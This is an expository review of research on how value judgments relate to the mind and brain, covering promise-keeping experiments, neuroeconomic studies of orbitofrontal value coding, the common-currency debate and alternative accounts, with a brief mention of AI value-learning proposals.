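# Explaining human value judgments by the cognitive systems that produce them

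## What does it mean to explain a value judgment by the system that produces it?

A value judgment is a verdict that an outcome, action or person is good or bad, right or wrong, better or worse. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists look for the processes in the mind and brain that produce these verdicts. Their work spans neuroeconomics, which studies how brains choose between options; moral neuroscience, which studies judgments of right and wrong; and affective neuroscience, which studies emotion. These fields mostly report correlations. A researcher finds that some measure of a mind or brain rises or falls with what a person says, picks or feels, and offers the measured process as an explanation of the judgment. Whether the process does explain the judgment depends on what the researcher measured as "the judgment" and on what counts as the system that produces it.

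### One promise, five things to measure

A single judgment can show the difficulty. In *Distinct Patterns of Cognitive Conflict Dynamics in Promise Keepers and Promise Breakers* (Calluso, Saulin and colleagues, 2018), students at the University of Bern played a game for real money. One player, the trustee, first promises to share "always" or "sometimes". An anonymous investor then decides whether to hand over two units of money, each worth half a Swiss franc. If the investor does, the experimenter multiplies the sum by five, and the trustee can send back half of the ten units or keep them all. Suppose a trustee promises "always" and sends back five units. She has given up 2.50 francs to keep her promise, although she has no reputation to protect, since her partner changes every round and never learns who she is. If asked why, she would say that keeping all the money would be wrong.

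A researcher could try to correlate something with any of five things: her report that it would be wrong, her choice, her feelings (the pull of the money, the guilt she expects), the computation (the steps that lead from the promise and the sums to a decision), or the activity of her brain. These five often do not change together.

What people say they would do and what they choose can easily differ. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) gave 43 adults 62 pairs of opposed statements, on subjects ranging from whether they drank Pepsi or Coke to whether they were willing to kill an innocent person. Participants picked one statement from each pair and said whether they would, hypothetically, take money to disavow it. Later they could sell the answer for up to 100 dollars by signing a document that stated the opposite. For every pair, more people sold than had said they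 would. The two offers differed slightly, since the hypothetical one concerned the belief or conduct itself and the real one required only a signature. Still, someone relying on the hypothetical answers would have reached a different conclusion about what people refuse to sell.

Different processes can also produce the same choice. Calluso and colleagues recorded the path of the computer mouse from a start button to the "yes" or "no" button, and took a bend towards the option not chosen as a sign of conflict. Of the 47 players they analysed, 23 kept their "always" promises every time, and their paths ran fairly straight. The other 24 broke such promises at least sometimes. When these players did keep one, their paths bent more than those of the first group and they took about a third of a second longer, although the investor received the same five units. The researchers could not be sure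 that the temptation of the money caused the bend, because indecision might also produce it.

Brain activity can differ where behaviour does not. In *The Neural Circuitry of a Broken Promise*, Baumgartner, Fischbacher and colleagues (2009) ran an earlier version of the game in a brain scanner. Players who would later cheat and players who would later share made equally strong promises and took equally long to make them. Yet the future cheats already showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontoinsular cortex, relative to rounds in which nobody could promise anything. Baumgartner and colleagues interpreted this as an emotional conflict, perhaps involving a guilty conscience. That interpretation relies on what earlier studies had associated with those regions. The sample was also narrow. According to a summary from NEJM, the medical journal, it consisted of 34 healthy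 male students, and the degrees of freedom in the group tests imply that those tests compared only 26.

### Judgments, preferences, desires, rewards and held values

Part of the difficulty is that "value" has several meanings. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and economists usually infer it from behaviour. Under the convention that Brosch and Sander (2013) describe in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, if a person chooses A over B, the researcher infers that A has the higher value for her. By that convention, a trustee who keeps all ten units and feels bad about it values the money more, and her judgment that she did wrong does not appear in the data.

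A desire is a felt pull towards something, which a person may act on or resist. A reward is an outcome that a person or animal will work for and learn from, and 2.50 francs can be a reward whether or not anyone thinks it good to take them. A value judgment classifies an act or outcome as good or bad, right or wrong, and people give a particular kind of reason for it. When Berns and colleagues asked their participants, 6 to 14 months later, how they had reached their answers, the participants cited right and wrong for 73.2% of the answers they had refused to sell, against 27.8% of those they had put up for sale. At the follow-up, 96.4% of the unsold answers were unchanged. A taste for Pepsi and a refusal to endorse killing look alike in the choice data, because both are recorded as a choice between two statements. The reasons people give and the prices they ask distinguish the two, though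 imperfectly, since participants gave some other rationale for about a quarter of the refusals.

People also differ in their motives for keeping promises. Baumgartner and colleagues distinguish people who keep promises because it will help them cooperate later from people who keep them because it is the right thing to do. Both groups prefer keeping promises to breaking them, and outside the laboratory they may behave identically for years, so the experiments use strangers who meet only once.

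People also hold values over long periods and carry them from one situation to the next. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted these into ten types that people in many cultures recognise, which Brosch and Sander list as self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle organised by two conflicts, one between self-interest and the interest of others, the other between openness to change and keeping things as they are. Conformity, which covers restraint from acts that would harm others or violate norms, fits the promise-keeper better than benevolence does, because Schwartz's benevolence concerns people with whom one has frequent personal contact and the investor is a stranger. Universalism, concern for the welfare of all people, might also fit, and we cannot tell from her choice alone which value led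 to it.

Held values predict behaviour to some extent. In a donation experiment that Brosch and Sander describe, participants with more self-centred values gave less to charity. But the link is sometimes weak. Brosch and Sander's standard example is the many people who call environmental protection an important value but do not live accordingly. Held values and likings may also have different bases in the brain. Brosch, Sander and two co-authors had people rate, on the same four-point scale, how important it was to them to do things like correct injustice and how much they liked things like eating an apple. Liking ratings correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and in two regions further back. Importance ratings correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum. As of 2013, no other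 imaging study had linked held values to the medial prefrontal cortex, and Brosch and Sander called for a replication.

### Three levels at which there is a system

"Underlying system" is as ambiguous as "value". The most useful way to define it comes from research on vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that any device that processes information has to be understood at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

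The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These conditions define addition uniquely. The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the smallest digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical parts. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since several algorithms can carry out one computation and many kinds of hardware can run one algorithm. A child with a pencil, for example, may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the cash register. The number of levels is not fixed. The earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology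 and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four, with an extra level at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

For the trustee in Bern, the system at the top level is a mapping from situations to verdicts. Two candidates show what is at stake. Let *g* be what keeping the promise is worth to her, in units of money. If she weighs things up, she keeps the promise when

5 + *g* > 10,

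that is, when *g* is greater than 5. If she follows a rule, she keeps the promise because she made it, whatever the sums. In the Bern game the sums never changed, so a weigher with a *g* of 8 and a rule-follower would act identically in every round. With a pot of 30 units, breaking the promise would gain the trustee 15. The weigher would now cheat, and the rule-follower would still send back half. They differ in what they compute, and an experimenter can find that out from behaviour alone by varying the stakes.

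The middle level concerns how she reaches her verdict. One rule-follower might check her promise and never look at the money. Another might work out both payoffs, be tempted by the larger one and resist it. Both would reach the same verdict however much money was at stake. The mouse paths are evidence about this level, and other behavioural evidence can be too. Marr replaced his first algorithm for depth perception with a second mainly because of how people performed in perceptual experiments, but he kept his account of what the visual system computes.

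The bottom level consists of neurons, chemical transmitters and brain regions, and the differences that Baumgartner and colleagues found belong here. Marr urged extreme caution in reasoning upwards from such findings to the algorithm, especially before one has a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent. He also pointed out that different phenomena need explaining at different levels. Afterimages are largely explained by the physical machinery of the eye and brain. But hardly anyone would accept an explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth if it didn't mention the drawing's two possible interpretations. Similarly, an explanation of why the trustee thinks she owes a stranger five units would be odd if it never mentioned the promise.

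Marr could derive the cash register's addition from a short list of conditions because everybody agrees on what a bill should do. The comparison with promises fails here, because people disagree about when a promise lapses and how far temptation excuses breaking it, so there is no such list. The "why" at the top level is therefore partly an ethical question, and describing what people's minds in fact compute may not answer it.

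### Tools that observe and tools that intervene

In single-neuron recording, a researcher places a fine electrode next to a nerve cell and counts its impulses with millisecond precision. Most of this work uses monkeys because it requires surgery. It records only a tiny fraction of the cells in any region.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It is safe for human volunteers and covers the whole brain, but it is slow and coarse. Berns and colleagues, for example, obtained one image every two seconds, in slices 3.5 millimetres thick. Brosch and Sander describe a typical experiment, in which people look at various goods and choose among them or rate them. The researcher uses these responses to estimate each item's subjective value, which is its worth to that person, and then searches for regions whose activity rises or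 falls with the estimate, called value signals. Many researchers think the brain uses a common currency for different kinds of goods, mainly because the value signals for food, money and social approval overlap.

Computational models supply the estimates. The researcher writes down an equation that turns the features of a situation into a probability of each choice, then adjusts its unknown quantities until the predictions match what people did. For a trustee who weighs things up, a common form would be

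P(keep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*g* − 5))),

where β stands for how consistently she acts on the difference between the two options. The fit is only as informative as the experiment. If the stakes never vary, the data fix the product β(*g* − 5) and cannot separate its two factors, and for someone who always keeps her promise they set no upper limit on it.

These three methods only observe the brain. Experimenters can change the offer, but a signal that accompanies the choice may still cause it, follow from it, or share a cause with it. To find out which, they have to alter the brain or find one that has already been altered.

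Lesion studies compare people or animals that have damage to a brain area with others that do not. Experimenters make the lesions in animals, but in people they result from strokes, tumours or injuries. This damage rarely follows the borders of a region, and researchers have to assume that the patients did not differ from the comparison group beforehand. Stimulation studies briefly change the activity of healthy tissue, usually with magnetic pulses or weak currents through the skull, and compare the effect with that of a sham procedure.

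Studies that observe a brain area and studies that intervene on it can support different conclusions about what it does. Imaging studies have repeatedly found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, while people deceive. But Calluso and colleagues cite one study in which patients with damage there behaved less honestly than other patients and healthy people, and another in which stimulation that made the area more excitable increased honesty. An area that is more active while people deceive may therefore be doing something other than causing the deception.

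### The regions and their unreliable names

A handful of regions turn up again and again.

| Region | Where it is | What researchers have linked it with |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | Low in the middle of the frontal lobes | Subjective value of goods (Brosch and Sander) |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | Above the eyes, partly overlapping the vmPFC in human studies | Subjective value of goods (Brosch and Sander) |
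| Ventral striatum | Deep below the frontal cortex | Receiving money (Brosch and Sander); breaking a promise (Baumgartner and colleagues) |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Inner surface of each hemisphere, towards the front | Conflict between responses (Baumgartner and colleagues) |
| dlPFC | Upper outer side of the frontal lobes | Control of responses; honesty (Calluso and colleagues) |
| Insula | Folded in beneath the frontal and temporal lobes | Bodily sensation and aversive feeling (Baumgartner and colleagues) |
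| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe | Arousal when someone contradicts a sacred value (Berns and colleagues) |
| Temporoparietal junction | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Values that people refuse to sell (Berns and colleagues) |

The names of brain regions are less exact than a table makes them look. Brosch and Sander list "VMPFC/OFC" as a single value region. Berns and colleagues base their prediction of vmPFC activity on two papers whose titles refer to the orbitofrontal cortex. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the "DLPFC" area they report as lying at the border with the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the region below it.

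Loose labels for brain regions make it hard to see whether two studies agree. Berns and colleagues found more activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex when people read statements they would later refuse to sell. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) reports that supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus when they stated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values. The inferior frontal gyrus makes up much of what other researchers call the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. So the two studies may have found opposite changes in neighbouring or even overlapping tissue, which the different names conceal. The results need not conflict, since reading a statement is a different task from declaring oneself ready to die for a value. The participants also differed,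 and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) cautions that studies like the Barcelona one selected people for ideological extremity.

### Why engineers took an interest

A leading proposal for building machines that act in line with human values is value learning, in which the machine infers what people value from their choices, words or other evidence. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, and Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed to ground the goals of such machines in the neuropsychology of values. They use "neuropsychology" very broadly, for research that correlates psychological function with the neural architecture beneath it. They argued that a machine that starts with a good guess about how human values are organised needs fewer examples to learn them, and so will do less harm if it acts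 while it is still learning. As a first sketch, they divided human values into three parts: one shared with other mammals (seven emotional systems, including care, fear and play), one that comes from human cognition, and one that comes from millennia of social and cultural history. Both are short position papers with no working system behind them, and Sarma and colleagues wanted researchers to replicate the key findings before anyone built on them. The worth of the proposal depends on what correlations between value judgments and the systems beneath them show about why people judge as they do, and on which correlations, if any, would be enough to guide the design of a machine.

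## Does the brain assign a value to each option before choosing?

Neuroeconomists have published hundreds of such correlations for choices between goods like juices, snacks and sums of money. Their usual explanation is that the brain gives each option a number, its subjective value, and then picks the option with the highest number. This evidence concerns valuation and bears on value judgments only indirectly, because a monkey that prefers grape juice does not judge that grape juice is good. But goods are convenient for testing the explanation, because an experimenter can measure juice in drops and offer the same trade many times.

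### From choices to numbers, and from numbers to neurons

A researcher can't ask a monkey what a drop of juice is worth to it, so she offers it trades. Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal. The researcher keeps one drop of A on offer and raises the amount of B. With one drop of B the monkey takes B on 2% of trials, with two drops on 12%, with three on 50% and with four on 88%. At three drops the monkey is indifferent, so one drop of A is worth three of B. If we take a drop of B as the unit, these invented data fit the same kind of equation as the one for the promise-keeper in Bern:

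P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*b* − 3*a*))),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of drops on offer and β is 2. The choices fix only the ratio of three to one, and the researcher could just as well call the values 30 and 10. She also has to assume that two drops are worth twice as much as one.

The next step is to work out what a neuron should do if it encodes one of these quantities.

| Offer | Value of the A offered | Value of the B offered | Usual choice | Value of the choice |
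|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | 3 | 1 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 1 of B | 6 | 1 | A | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | 6 | 3 | A | 6 |

The researcher records from a neuron during many such trials and checks which column its firing follows. A neuron that follows the last column fires equally for two drops of A and six drops of B, despite the difference in volume and taste. In another monkey that is indifferent between one drop of A and two of B, the same kind of neuron should fire equally for two drops of A and four of B.

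Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, used this method with macaques. The animals generally preferred grape juice to apple juice but sometimes chose apple when there was a lot of it (Harvard, *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics*, 2007). The researchers found three kinds of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), described in Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. The activity of offer value cells varied with the value of one of the two juices on offer, and that of chosen value cells with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Taste cells responded differently depending on which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount. These three variables explained the population's activity better than many others the researchers tested, including the total value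 of the two offers and the difference between them.

Of the three kinds of cell, the chosen value cells are the strongest evidence for a common scale, because only they put both juices on one scale. Within one session, the value of the A on offer is always three times the number of drops, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether an offer value cell tracks the juice's value or its amount.

### What two hundred imaging studies agree on

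In people, researchers mostly have to rely on fMRI. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 published fMRI studies with 3,857 participants, a median of 17 per study. The outcomes included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as more valuable than another if participants would have chosen it. They excluded comparisons in which the original researchers had inferred value from the brain activity itself, and analyses that covered only a region chosen in advance. For every point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that had reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres. They then scattered the peaks at random thousands of times to see how much clustering chance would produce.

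Of the 200 studies that reported more activity for more valuable outcomes, 56% had a peak in the vmPFC, compared with 15.6% of the 77 that reported less activity for more valuable outcomes. Peaks in the vmPFC were more common while people were weighing up a decision (22 of 27 studies) than when they received the outcome (72 of 140). They were about as common for money (46 of 82 studies) as for rewards such as drinks, smells and attractive faces (17 of 33). Two areas, one in the vmPFC and one in the ventral striatum, met all of Bartra and colleagues' criteria for a general value signal. More valuable outcomes predominantly raised activity in these areas, both during the decision and on receipt, and for both kinds of reward.

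Activity in the anterior insula rose with both larger rewards and larger penalties, which suggests that it follows arousal or the importance of the event rather than value. Researchers cannot tell such a signal from a value signal in an experiment that offers only rewards. The striatum showed both kinds of signal, with the purer value responses towards the front and bottom.

These percentages measure how far studies agree on a location, not how strongly activity follows value. They are also coarse, because the sphere around each peak has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, roughly the size of each of the two final patches. Money and juice could activate separate groups of neurons within that space, or the same neurons on different scales. To show a shared scale, a researcher would have to find that a person has the same neural response to a drink and to the smallest sum of money the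 person would accept for it.

### The argument that consistent choosers need a common currency

Many neuroeconomists expected to find such a scale before they looked for it. They often trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 analysis of a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, she wins 2^(*n*−1) dollars. Each possible value of *n* adds (1/2)^*n* × 2^(*n*−1) = 1/2 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet people are unwilling to pay even 10 dollars to play. To explain this, Bernoulli proposed that the subjective value of money grows as the logarithm of the amount. The expected logarithm of the winnings equals the logarithm of 2, so a player who considers nothing else should value the game the same as a sure 2 dollars. The common currency hypothesis extends this idea from money to everything, including effort and delay.

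The main theoretical argument that the brain assigns a value to each option before choosing starts from consistency. Suppose someone compares apartments two at a time and takes whichever is better on two of three criteria.

| Apartment | Monthly rent | Size | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 square metres | 20 minutes |
| B | 1,000 | 60 square metres | 30 minutes |
| C | 1,100 | 50 square metres | 10 minutes |

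Suppose someone chooses A over B because it is cheaper and nearer, B over C because it is cheaper and larger, and C over A because it is larger and nearer. No value function *v* fits these choices, because it would need *v*(A) > *v*(B), *v*(B) > *v*(C) and *v*(C) > *v*(A), which together imply *v*(A) > *v*(A). Values can describe the choices only if the value of A changes with the alternative, so that it is high next to B and low next to C.

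Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that a value function can describe someone's choices if and only if her preferences are transitive, meaning free of cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People and animals mostly have transitive preferences. A brain that gave each option a value regardless of the alternatives, and then chose the option with the highest value, would necessarily produce transitive preferences.

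The argument shows that a common currency would be enough to make choices consistent, but not that a brain needs one. Someone who always takes the cheapest apartment, and looks at size only to break a tie, chooses consistently without ever combining rent and size into a single value. An economist could still write down numbers that reproduce her choices. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry but may have none. Most economists claim only that people choose as if they assigned such numbers, while neuroeconomists generally went further and looked for the numbers in the brain. Hayden and Niv think the neuroeconomists treated a hypothesis as an axiom. They also point out that Bernoulli's own example fits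 badly, because a curve that flattens quickly enough to explain how little people will pay for the coin game fails for other choices.

### Measuring value without measuring choice

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. Their most general objection is that value is hard to measure from choices, because choices depend on more than what the options are worth. Animals tend to press the same button again, or to switch because they expect a source to run out. Experimenters can also change which snack people prefer just by drawing their attention to one. If a researcher includes all of these influences in the value, so that an apple is worth one thing after an orange and another after an apple, then the value explains nothing that the recent events and choices didn't already explain.

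Suppose a researcher records neurons that follow an animal's preferences perfectly. To show that they encode value and not just preference, she needs a case in which the two differ, but preference is her only measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had accepted ten years earlier that researchers can measure subjective value only through choices. The best reply available to them is that measured values lead to predictions that could turn out false. If one drop of A is worth three of B, and one drop of B is worth two of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C. Neural responses can also be tested this way. In *OFC two-component options*, on his laboratory's website, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz describes monkeys that drank a mixture of blackcurrant and grape juice for some time. They became less willing to give up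 blackcurrant for grape, and the responses of OFC neurons to the mixtures shifted in line with the new exchange rate. If the neurons had merely labelled the mixtures, their responses should not have changed.

But preference changed along with value in that experiment, so it doesn't settle the question Hayden and Niv raise. They propose two stricter tests. First, if each of two pictures promises 0.1 millilitres of juice, a new combination of both should evoke the same response as a single picture that promises 0.2. Second, the response should not change when an experimenter changes preferences by mere exposure. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had done the first test. For the second, they cite evidence that activity in the OFC does change when experimenters shift preferences in ways that should not affect the value of the goods.

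Different ways of measuring value also give conflicting results. People may choose one gamble over another yet ask a higher price for the one they turned down. If both answers came from the same stored value, they should agree. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose work Hayden and Niv draw on here, concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them. A defender of stored values can reply that setting a price is a different task, in which something else distorts the answer. That may be true, but the defender must then say which method measures the stored value accurately, and imaging studies have used several.

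### Neurons that adjust to what is on offer

In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when it was the worse reward C. Hayden and Niv conclude that such neurons encode a relative preference. A relative preference is the result of a comparison, so the finding doesn't show what the brain compared.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported the opposite. A neuron that encoded the value of apple juice did so whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reconcile the two findings through range adaptation. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 20 times a second. If the offers of apple juice in a session go up to four drops, two drops make it fire 10 times a second. If they go up to ten drops,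 two drops make it fire only four times a second. Its firing rate still rises linearly with the amount of juice, but less steeply. Full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, so a neuron's response could stay the same when the alternative changes from one trial to the next and still differ between sessions.

Range adaptation rescues the idea of a value scale but makes the scale harder to read. If the rest of the brain simply compared firing rates, widening the range of one juice would make that juice look worse. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences do not change with the range, so something later in the circuit must correct for it. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that neurons tied to particular juices in one context become tied to other juices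 when the context changes. To read a value from these neurons, a researcher would therefore need to know which goods were on offer and in what range.

The evidence is more mixed when the options appear one after the other. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found that many OFC neurons encode the difference in value once the second option appears. That difference was one of the quantities that had explained the 2006 recordings less well. Hayden and Niv report the same encoding in neighbouring regions, and add that even the response to the first option reflects how likely the animal is to choose it.

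A common currency also requires the brain to add up the different attributes that make an option attractive. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list studies in which OFC neurons appear to do this, combining the amount of juice with either the delay or the effort involved. In one of the studies they list, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and OFC activity followed that exchange rate too. But in a study by Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, monkeys gave up water to learn early how a gamble had turned out. Their choices combined the value of the water with the value of the information, while OFC neurons encoded both with no systematic tendency to combine them. If the monkeys' choices depend on a total, it must be computed outside OFC or at a later step.

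### Attention, vigour and action plans

A more valuable option also attracts more attention, raises arousal and makes an animal move more vigorously to get it. Any of these could make a neuron's activity correlate with value even if the neuron has no part in valuation. Defenders have done most to rule out action plans. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes 786 neurons from the OFC of two monkeys, whose responses typically did not depend on where on the screen the offers appeared. The same laboratory also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex of the same animals during the same task. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports that neurons there encoded the eye movement with which the monkey made its choice, a signal absent from the OFC. Together, these results are good evidence that action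 plans are not the source of value signals in monkey OFC. In mice, however, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found the same three groups of neurons in a corresponding area tied to places rather than to juices, as reported in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*.

Attention is harder to exclude. An experimenter can track where an animal looks but not what it attends to without looking, and Hayden and Niv doubt that anyone can fully control for attention. Adding more controls also makes the task more artificial, so we may learn little from the results about how animals choose elsewhere.

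Neurons can also appear to encode value by chance when an experiment uses only a few rewards. Suppose a neuron responds with a different strength to each of three rewards, for reasons unrelated to value. The three responses can fall in six orders. The response rises steadily with value in one order and falls steadily in another, so a third of such neurons would appear to encode value. Hayden and Niv suspect something of this kind, because in OFC recordings some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less and most do neither. With six different offers, the chance falls to 2 in 720. Experiments that vary the amounts, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's did, are therefore much less prone to this error than those with a few fixed rewards.

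### Choosing by rule or by habit

Psychologists have described many ways of choosing that never assign a value to a whole option. In the priority heuristic, the chooser compares the options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. This rule can reproduce many of the puzzling patterns in people's choices between gambles, including some cycles, in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. People who uncover information piece by piece in experiments tend to compare all the options on one feature before turning to another, which would be an odd way to calculate each option's total value.

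A system that works by such rules may still contain signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a new home. Sites differ in about 20 respects that matter to the bees, but a scout typically checks only three or four of them, and poorly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and advertises it, other bees go to look, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. The strength of a scout's advertisement correlates weakly with the site's overall value, yet no bee has computed that value. Each scout arguably makes a rough valuation, but only of one site and from a few features, and the swarm's decision comes mostly from the competition for followers.

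The invented monkey could equally be following a rule: take A unless there are more than three drops of B for each drop of A. Its choices would be the same as before, apart from the noise. Defenders can use a third juice to distinguish the two explanations. If the monkey assigns values to A, B and C, the rate at which it trades A for C can be predicted from the other two rates, whereas three separate rules could set any rates. Human and animal choices are generally transitive, which supports the defenders because separate rules would always agree only by coincidence. So does the finding, cited by Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, that people with damage to the OFC make intransitive choices more often than others do. This evidence is weaker against a single rule applied consistently, such as always taking the cheapest apartment.

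Habit can also produce choices without assigning a value to each option. In reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward, some algorithms learn a policy directly, which means they adjust the probability of each action without estimating its worth. Hayden and Niv describe one with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more than that, and less likely to repeat one that brings less. Suppose four levers deliver one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up always pressing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No policy earns more juice, but these strengths don't show that the fourth lever is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

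Some experiments suggest that people learn in this way. In one by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. It had been the right choice in its original pair, unlike the rewarding option. If participants had valued all the options on one absolute scale, they would easily have chosen the rewarding option. A separate scale for each pair would also fit the result, but it would not be a common currency.

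Padoa-Schioppa replies that values in economic choice and values in learning theory "have nothing to do with one another" (reported in Barack 2025, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*). His monkeys are no longer learning anything by the time he records from them. The distinction is reasonable, and it narrows the theory considerably. The OFC recordings would then concern deliberate choices between familiar goods, and the theory would not cover much of what people and animals do from habit.

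### Value signals almost everywhere

Value signals appear all over the brain, which would be surprising if the brain computed values in one place. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point to areas that control movement and even to the primary visual cortex. They discuss a study, co-authored by Hayden, that found overlapping value signals in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum of monkeys performing the same task. Signals for the chosen option appeared earlier in the striatum, and only activity there predicted the decision before the monkey made it. Stott and Redish had seen a similar order in rats, with signals appearing in the striatum before the OFC.

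They consider three explanations. The areas might all be doing the same calculation, which they think unlikely because the signals differ in detail. Value might adjust activity that serves some other purpose, as when a neuron in the visual system fires more for a target that brings a larger reward. Or the brain might have several systems for making decisions, each with its own way of valuing. Those systems could then rank the same options differently, and something would have to settle the conflict.

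Defenders of this view accept that value signals appear in many brain regions. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, a study in the Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tradition, opens by citing about a dozen papers on such signals. It sets the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) apart because electrical stimulation there alters choices. But according to *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024), it remains unknown whether the OFC computes the values of the offers or receives them from elsewhere. The researchers examined the taste area of the insula, a natural candidate source when the options are juices, and found that its neurons represented the flavour, amount and value of the juice that the monkey chose.

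### Options that share no scale

All of this assumes that each option has a single worth for the brain to represent. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that this is false for many everyday choices. Their example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite her) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The committee can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown hold that no further quantity, such as "academic quality", determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh three points of teaching. They call the standard that makes a particular comparison possible a "covering value", and claim that there is no universal one.

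One could reply that committees do hire people, and that from hundreds of such appointments an economist could work out how many citations a committee traded for a point of teaching. This would show that a scale can describe the committee's choices but, as with the billiards player, not that the members used one. They may simply have decided that the department needed a teacher this year. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they can't prove there is no universal scale. They argue instead that inconsistent choices, which would be puzzling if there were one, are what we should expect without it. Without a common scale, they think, a chooser has to go by how the options rank on each standard, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting then limits how consistent she can be. The apartment hunter, who ranks three apartments on three counts and ends up with circular preferences,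 is an example.

Brain activity that rises with the value of both money and faces shows that the brain represents how good an option is by the standard in use. That standard may change from one task to the next, and most experiments set it in advance by telling people what to rate or choose. Finding such activity with imaging is therefore not enough to settle whether the brain assigns a value to each option before choosing.

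### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of the task

In the early 2010s some researchers proposed a different account of the OFC, the region where the clearest value signals come from. They suggested that it represents the state of the task, meaning the animal's current situation and what can happen next. Barack gives the example of a pedestrian waiting to cross a road. Standing on the south side is one state. If she goes now, she has a 0.6 probability of reaching the north side and a 0.4 probability of ending up in the hospital. If she waits for the light, she stays where she is. On this account, the OFC holds a map of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. The map can include facts that she has to infer because she can't see them.

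This account fits several findings that value theory has trouble explaining. OFC neurons encode which rule currently applies in a sorting task, although a rule has no particular value. In an imaging experiment by Schuck and colleagues, people saw a face and a house together and judged the age of one of them. They had to remember which category they were judging and which they had judged before. Within the OFC, only the inner part carried all of this hidden information. Animals without an OFC can still learn which objects bring reward, so the OFC can't be the only place where the brain stores their value.

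The map theory also has problems. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex seem to represent task states too, so the theory may not identify anything special about the OFC. In experiments by Baxter and colleagues, monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones on a task that required choosing one kind of picture four times in a row before switching to another. The monkeys had to keep track of their current strategy without a cue, which the map theory predicts would be hard after OFC damage.

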